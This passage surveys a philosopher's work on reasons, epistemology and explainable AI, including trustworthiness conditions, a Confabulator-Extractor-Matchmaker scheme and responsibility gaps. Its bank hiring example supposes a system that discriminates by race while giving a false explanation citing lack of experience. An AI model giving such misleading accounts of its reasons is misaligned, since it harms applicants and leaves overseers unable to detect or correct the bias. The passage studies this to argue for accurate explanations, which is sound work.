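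Glock and Schmidt also allow goals to be reasons. If someone asks what a woman's reason is for running to the bus stop, we can answer "catching the bus". This isn't a fact, since she hasn't caught it yet. They also argue against treating her goal as the possible fact that she catches the bus. Their example is two people whose friend Jack keeps asking for favours. Dilara finds it easy to refuse, and her goal is simply to say no. Boris finds it hard, so his goal is to *get himself* to say no, and he gives himself a pep talk. If we describe Dilara's goal as bringing it about that she says no, we confuse it with Boris's.

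Alvarez had objected that if goals were reasons, a dog digging for a bone would be acting for a reason. Glock and Schmidt see nothing wrong with that. Alvarez had also argued that reasons are premises of good reasoning and that goals are not premises. Glock and Schmidt reply that the first claim is disputed, citing Logins and an article by Schmidt herself. But the case of the roses shows only that some premises aren't reasons. To answer Alvarez, they need examples of reasons that aren't premises. Logins tried to provide some, but Kietzmann says he did not succeed.

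Rules can be reasons too. Glock and Schmidt discuss Julie, who would rather drop her shoes where she stands but puts them in the cabinet because that is the rule at her daycare. They think she acts on the rule itself, not on a goal of obeying rules. Psychologists and philosophers who explain every action by a goal would instead say that she aims to follow the rule. Glock and Schmidt call their own explanation *enkratic*, after the philosophers' word for people who are moved by what they ought to do.

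This affects how we explain what people do. A *rationalizing explanation* makes an action intelligible by citing the goals and information that led to it. Traditional explanations cite mental states, such as the runner's desire to catch the bus and her belief that running will help. On Glock and Schmidt's view, we can instead cite the goal itself and the fact that the bus is coming, or, in Julie's case, the rule. They point to a study in which three-year-olds predicted people's behaviour better from rules than from mental states. The study is evidence of how children understand others, but it doesn't show what moves people to act. Glock and Schmidt accept that Julie must be aware of the rule, and a defender of the traditional view will say that her awareness explains what she does. The Swiss grant for the Zurich project and the grant for Explainable Intelligent Systems supported this paper.

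### Starting epistemology from reasons

Schmidt holds that reasons come first, and she explains what people ought to do or believe by the reasons they have. In her view, people may believe something if they have sufficient reason to, and ought to believe it if their reason is conclusive. One rival in epistemology is the *knowledge-first* approach, which explains justification in terms of knowledge. In a 2020 chapter summarised on PhilPeople, Schmidt argues that her approach better explains the special role of perception and how far justification extends.

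J. L. Austin thought that when we see a pig standing in plain view, we no longer need evidence that it is there. Schmidt (2023), in *Facts about incoherence as non-evidential epistemic reasons*, thinks we still have a reason to believe it, namely the fact that there is a pig in front of us. How far justification extends is harder to settle. Someone with excellent evidence for a false belief seems justified although she lacks knowledge, and Schmidt can say that she has good reasons. A knowledge-first philosopher can answer that the person does *know* her evidence.

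A reason can justify a belief only if the believer *has* it. A muddy footprint under a window may point to a burglar, but it can't justify the detective's suspicion before she learns of it. Schmidt cites her 2019 article for this condition. According to her 2023 paper, a person who becomes aware that her beliefs conflict thereby has that fact as a reason. This leaves open whether someone can have this kind of awareness without using concepts, a question from her work on perception.

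The strength of a reason may also depend on what is at stake. A waiter's word that a dish contains no nuts is good enough for most diners, but perhaps not for someone with a severe allergy. In "Reasons, attenuators, and virtue" (2023), Schmidt argues that the danger weakens the allergic diner's reason to believe the waiter. On another account, the danger gives the diner a separate reason against believing him.

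### Incoherent beliefs and epistemic dilemmas

If all reasons for belief came from evidence, epistemologists would gain little from talking about reasons instead of evidence. Schmidt therefore looks for a reason that does not come from evidence, and finds one in a case about Agatha Christie's detectives. Miss Marple examines a crime scene and tells Hercule Poirot that the evidence points to the vicar. For once she is mistaken, but Poirot trusts her. He then examines the scene himself and concludes that the vicar is innocent, while still believing that the evidence shows the vicar's guilt.

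When Poirot notices this, he has a reason to suspend judgment about both matters and go over the evidence again. Yet the clash between his beliefs doesn't make it any more or less likely that the vicar did it. Schmidt accepts that the clash shows that some of his evidence is misleading, but she thinks it would be a reason to suspend judgment even if it didn't show this.

In *Incoherence, inquiry, and suspension*, McHugh (2023) agrees that evidence is not the only thing that matters here. But he defends the reply that, even if incoherence gives Poirot a reason, it isn't a reason for an attitude that is an alternative to belief. It might only be a reason to look into the case again, for instance. People sometimes do this without giving up a belief, as when someone checks the oven although she is sure she turned it off.

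Schmidt answered McHugh and three other commentators in "Replies to critics" (2024), where, according to PhilPeople, she discusses whether such reasons bear on single attitudes or only on combinations of them. In the 2023 paper she had argued that they bear on each attitude. Poirot can't tell which of his beliefs is at fault, and he can't properly reopen a question while treating it as settled. The argument is convincing for Poirot because he has a belief that counts against what he is sure of, which the person checking the oven does not.

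Poirot's state of mind is close to one that the *Enkratic Requirement* forbids, in which someone believes what her evidence supports while also believing that her evidence does not support it. Some philosophers think this can be rational when a person has misleading evidence about her evidence. Schmidt defends the requirement in a co-written chapter published in 2026. She was also an editor of *Epistemic Dilemmas and Epistemic Normativity*, a volume of twelve papers published the same year. If Poirot were in an epistemic dilemma, he would break some requirement even if he suspended judgment.

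## How she came to explainable AI and what she brought to it

According to Schmidt and Steffen, Kevin Baum asked Schmidt whether she would like to go further into explainable AI. Baum is a philosopher and computer scientist who was then at Saarland and now works at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. The topic seemed important to her, and it connected with her work on explaining human action. She doesn't say when he asked, but they published their first paper together in September 2017, so he probably asked that year or earlier.

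She told Steffen this at AISoLA, a conference where computer scientists discuss AI with philosophers, lawyers and psychologists. AISoLA's *Preface* (2025) mentions 23 interviews there over five days but doesn't give the year. It was almost certainly 2023, when the conference met in Crete in October. Schmidt and Baum helped to organise part of that meeting, according to PhilEvents' *Normative Perspectives on and Societal Implications of AI Systems*. *Let's Talk AI*, the introduction to the interviews by Steffen, Lee and Steffen (2025), also refers to a book from 2023 as last year's, which suggests they wrote it in 2024.

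### The honest merchant and the bank

The 2017 paper is five pages long but contains many of the ideas Schmidt developed later. In *Two Challenges for CI Trustworthiness and How to Address Them* ("CI" stands for computational intelligence), Baum, Köhl and Schmidt ask what would make it reasonable to trust an AI system. They begin with Kant's example of a merchant who worries about his reputation and so never cheats his customers. The customers can rely on him to be honest, but he isn't trustworthy, because only self-interest keeps him honest.

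Trustworthy people can also explain themselves. Someone who breaks a promise to help a friend move house may lose the friend's trust. She may keep it by explaining that she had to take her father to hospital, but only if that is really why she didn't come.

Baum and his co-authors draw four conditions from these cases. An AI system is fully trustworthy if and only if it generally does its task competently, does it for permissible reasons, can explain what it does by citing those reasons, and explains it accurately.

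They apply the conditions to a bank's automated hiring system, which ranks a young black woman last among the applicants. She wants to know whether this was fair. The bank could give her a record of every neuron in the system's network and every signal that passed through it. This would truly explain what caused the ranking, but it wouldn't help her. She needs a rationalizing explanation, which would give the system's goal, perhaps to rank applicants by qualification, and the information it used, perhaps their work experience. If she learns that she came last because she lacks the experience the job requires, she can see that the decision was permissible.

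Suppose, however, that the system ranked her last because it treats people of colour as less qualified, but its explanation cites her lack of experience. This explanation makes the decision look permissible but is false. Baum and colleagues think that an accurate explanation that revealed the bias would damage the system's trustworthiness less than the false one. People would at least know that nothing was hidden, and engineers could try to correct the bias. The system would still fail the second condition, because its reasons would be just as bad.

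An explanation must also be *graspable*, meaning that it uses only concepts the person can understand. The system might detect a property that makes someone the perfect employee but for which people have no concept. Baum and colleagues call it "blagh". Telling the applicant that her rival has blagh would be accurate but useless. Schmidt had long argued that people can *see* things without having concepts for them, but the applicant needs the concept to think about what she is told.

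The bank could test for discrimination by changing only the applicant's race, resubmitting her application, and seeing whether she moves up the list. This would be a good test, and one might object that it lets her manage without a rationalizing explanation. But it would work by revealing what information the system uses, which is half of such an explanation, so Baum and colleagues could welcome it.

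### Several explanations for one sorted list

Trained systems are hard to explain accurately because nobody has written down exactly what they are supposed to do. Baum and colleagues contrast the hiring system with a simple program that sorts whole numbers, turning [3, 5, 0] into [0, 3, 5]. We can state the sorting program's goal precisely. Its output must contain the same numbers as the input, and no number may be smaller than the one before it.

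"Choose the best applicant!" is not precise in this way. Developers train the hiring system and hope it acquires a suitable conception of a good applicant. They can't be sure which goal it has acquired or what information guides it, so they can't be sure that either is permissible. Baum and colleagues call this the *permissibility-accuracy challenge*. The record of the system's signals is accurate, but nobody can make much sense of it, so they add a *graspability-accuracy challenge*, which is to express the system's actual goals and information in concepts that people have.

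The sorting program shows that we can't infer a system's goals and information from its inputs and outputs alone. Baum and colleagues write a rationalizing explanation as a pair ⟨G, Λ⟩, where G is the set of goals and Λ is the information used to achieve them. One candidate explanation of the output [0, 3, 5] combines the goal of sorting with the information that 0 < 3 and 3 < 5. Another combines the same goal with the information that 0 < 3 and 5 > 3. Both fit the output, and we can't tell from it whether the program uses "less than", "greater than" or neither.

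Even the program's goal may be uncertain. Suppose we have tested the program only on lists that run from largest to smallest, such as [5, 3, 0]. It returns [0, 3, 5], but it would do the same if its goal were to reverse lists. We can rule this out by trying [3, 5, 0], which would give [0, 5, 3] if reversed. But we can't find out which of the two comparisons the program makes by trying more lists, because the output is the same either way.

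Baum and colleagues call this problem *explanatory underdetermination*. It is harmless in a sorting program, but in the bank's case, the same rankings may fit one explanation based on experience and another based on race.

They propose a three-part mechanism to deal with it. The *Confabulator* uses only the system's inputs and outputs to construct candidate explanations that people can grasp. A group of human experts or a second AI system could do this. Any candidate that is accurate is so only by luck. The *Extractor* obtains the actual explanation from inside the system, probably in a form that people can't understand, such as the record of signals.

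The *Matchmaker* then looks for a candidate that corresponds to the actual explanation. The candidate must explain the same outputs from the same inputs and be permissible if and only if the actual explanation is. A bank worried about discrimination could use the Confabulator to generate explanations that involve racial bias and see whether the Matchmaker finds a match.

The Matchmaker has to preserve whether the actual explanation is permissible, which is difficult because this is just what the applicant wanted to know and nobody can tell it from the signals. Baum and colleagues describe what each part should do but not how to build it, and they expect difficult obstacles. In a footnote they mention one, which is how to be certain that the explaining components are trustworthy. If the Matchmaker is another trained system, the applicant can ask the same questions about it as about the hiring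 system, and adding a mechanism to explain the Matchmaker would only raise them again.

### The Explainable Intelligent Systems project

Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS) grew out of teaching at Saarland. Baum had developed a lecture course called "Ethics for Nerds" with the computer scientist Holger Hermanns and the philosopher Sarah Sterz, and they first offered it in 2016. In Saarland University's *How does artificial intelligence make decisions?*, Baum recalls that explainability seemed important for many of the things society wants from AI. He and his colleagues wanted to know why it was important, and whether the methods computer scientists were producing could do what people expected of them.

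The project began with a planning grant of €149,900 for April to December 2019, according to the Volkswagen Foundation's *Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS)*. The foundation then awarded a full grant of €1,859,990, which ran from May 2021 to May 2024. Lena Kästner, then a junior professor of philosophy at Saarland, led the project. She worked there with Hermanns, the philosopher Ulla Wessels, the legal scholar Georg Borges and the psychologist Markus Langer. The University of Bayreuth is also listed as a partner on the project's website, Explainable Intelligent Systems.

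Schmidt was one of the project's principal investigators and took part from its planning year. In July 2019, she reported on the website that she, Baum and Kästner had just presented the project's core ideas at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Once the full grant began, she ran the Dortmund side with Sara Mann, a doctoral researcher. The project also organised a workshop series, "Issues in Explainable AI", with partners in Cambridge, Delft and Hannover, according to TU Dortmund's *New Collaborative Project on AI Decisions*.

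Schmidt is a principal investigator for trustworthy AI at the Lamarr Institute and, according to TU Dortmund, its Values Chair. The institute and EIS jointly organised the part of the Crete conference that she and Baum helped to run.

### Who is responsible for a machine's advice

In 2021, Schmidt and seven colleagues published a model of what explanations of AI systems are for. They start from the *stakeholders*, the people with an interest in a system, and what each wants from it. According to the summary on PhilPeople, researchers often don't make clear how their methods are supposed to satisfy these wishes.

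Many people want someone to be responsible when a decision goes wrong. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel et al., 2022), which Schmidt co-wrote, describes the imaginary case of Herbert, a personnel manager who rejects April, a black applicant, because of her race and gender. We can rightly blame Herbert, but if a fully automated system rejects her on the same grounds, there may be nobody to blame. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*.

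Baum and colleagues give two reasons against blaming the system's developers instead. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen the discrimination, and if only the developers were responsible, the companies that use the system would have little incentive to be careful. Their solution is often to let a person like Herbert decide, with the system only giving him recommendations.

This doesn't close the gap if Herbert can't tell what a recommendation is based on, because responsibility requires a certain awareness of what one is doing. If he follows an opaque recommendation, he may be responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her.

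An explanation is especially useful when Herbert and the system disagree. Suppose he would put April first and the system puts her last. If he learns that it relied on a gap in her experience, he can reread her CV and may change his mind. If it relied on her postcode, he can overrule it. Baum and colleagues conclude that explanations in terms of reasons often suit someone in Herbert's position best.

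This assumes that the system has reasons to cite. Graff rejects that idea in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* and cites the 2022 paper as one that defends it. A factor can affect a decision without being a reason for it. Lack of sleep, for example, may make a judge harsher, but it isn't her reason for a harsh sentence. So a method that shows only which factors affected an AI system's output doesn't show that any of them was the system's reason.

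Schmidt has since defended the idea in a talk. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue that we can sometimes fittingly explain a system's outputs by its own practical reasons. Their argument starts from the claim that people use AI systems because the systems do their jobs so well. But thermostats also do their job well, and few people would say that a thermostat has reasons, so the argument depends a good deal on what else an AI system needs in order to have them.

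In the interview, Schmidt says that AI systems plausibly lack what the philosopher Helen Steward calls *two-way powers*. Someone at an open fridge can take the apple juice or leave it, but a fragile glass breaks when struck. If AI systems are more like the glass in this respect and still have reasons, then acting for reasons doesn't require two-way powers.

Schmidt has also considered whether courts may rely on software's output. Suppose that 95 of the 100 people at a concert got in without paying. Any one of them is then 95 percent likely not to have paid, but it seems wrong for a court to hold one person liable on this basis alone. Legal theorists call this *bare statistical evidence*, and a risk score may seem to be evidence of the same kind. In a 2023 article with Andreas Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Maximilian Köhl, Schmidt discussed *State v. Loomis*, an American case about such a score. They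 argued that probabilities calculated by software are sometimes more than bare statistics and can then meet the standard of proof.

### Whether reliability is enough

By the time of the interview, Schmidt was defining a user's trust in an autonomous AI system as *reasonable* only when the system is trustworthy and the user can know that it is. A system is trustworthy for a particular user only if it has the same goal as that user and is competent at pursuing it, using the information that matters in the context. Unlike the 2017 conditions, this definition doesn't require the system to explain itself, although an explanation may be how the user comes to know that it is trustworthy. Schmidt wrote about this role of explanations in a German book chapter in 2022.

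Under this definition, a system can also be trustworthy for one person but not for another. A hiring system's goals might match a bank's goal of filling a post quickly but not an applicant's goal of having her application considered fairly.

A critic may say that we should test AI systems thoroughly and stop worrying about how they work. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, discuss a view of this kind called *computational reliabilism*. Its defenders accept that AI systems are opaque and base their confidence on signs of reliability, such as technical robustness and a good fit with established scientific practice. Durán and Pozzi present this as an account of when we can *rely* on a system. They think trust also requires something like goodwill or commitment, and philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could offer that.

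Schmidt can answer with the example of the merchant. His record is perfect, but he might still cheat a traveller who will never come back and can't harm his reputation. Similarly, we may not be able to tell from a record of correct outputs what goal a system is pursuing, for example if we test a sorting program only on lists that run from largest to smallest. More varied tests would help, but only if we know which differences to test for.

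Her other answer is about knowledge. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, consider a doctor who uses an opaque AI system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. They accept that such systems are often very accurate, but argue that the doctor who relies on the prediction doesn't know whether the cancer will return, even with evidence that the system is reliable. Knowledge requires *safety*, which means that the belief could not easily have been false, and they think the doctor's belief is not safe.

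A reliabilist will reply that if the system is right in 98 cases out of 100, the doctor could not so easily have been wrong. Doctors also rely on thermometers without knowing how they work. The best response is probably that safety depends partly on what the doctor can check. A doctor who doubts a thermometer can try another one, but cannot quickly check a prediction about the next ten years.

Even if this is right, the doctor may be justified in using the system. Patients may do better when doctors follow well-tested predictions than when they ignore them, whether or not the doctors have knowledge in the strict sense. Schmidt and colleagues end by suggesting practical ways to improve doctors' position.

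The seriousness of a mistake about cancer matters to their argument. In her chapter "Stakes and Understanding the Decisions of Artificial Intelligent Systems", parts of which she presented at AISoLA, Schmidt argues that the stakes also affect whether someone *understands* an AI system's output. She thinks it is easier to understand why a system produced an output when little depends on that output. An explanation that is good enough for a film recommendation may therefore not be good enough for a judge deciding on a sentence.

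One could object that the judge understands just as much in either case and only needs to understand more when the stakes are high. Schmidt can accept that the amount stays the same, because her claim is mainly about *outright* understanding, that is, whether we can say without qualification that someone understands why the system gave its output. The amount required for that may rise with the stakes. She told Steffen that she would like to work with psychologists to find out whether higher stakes affect how well people think they understand an output. This would be worth knowing, but it would not settle the philosophical question, because people can be wrong about how well they understand something.
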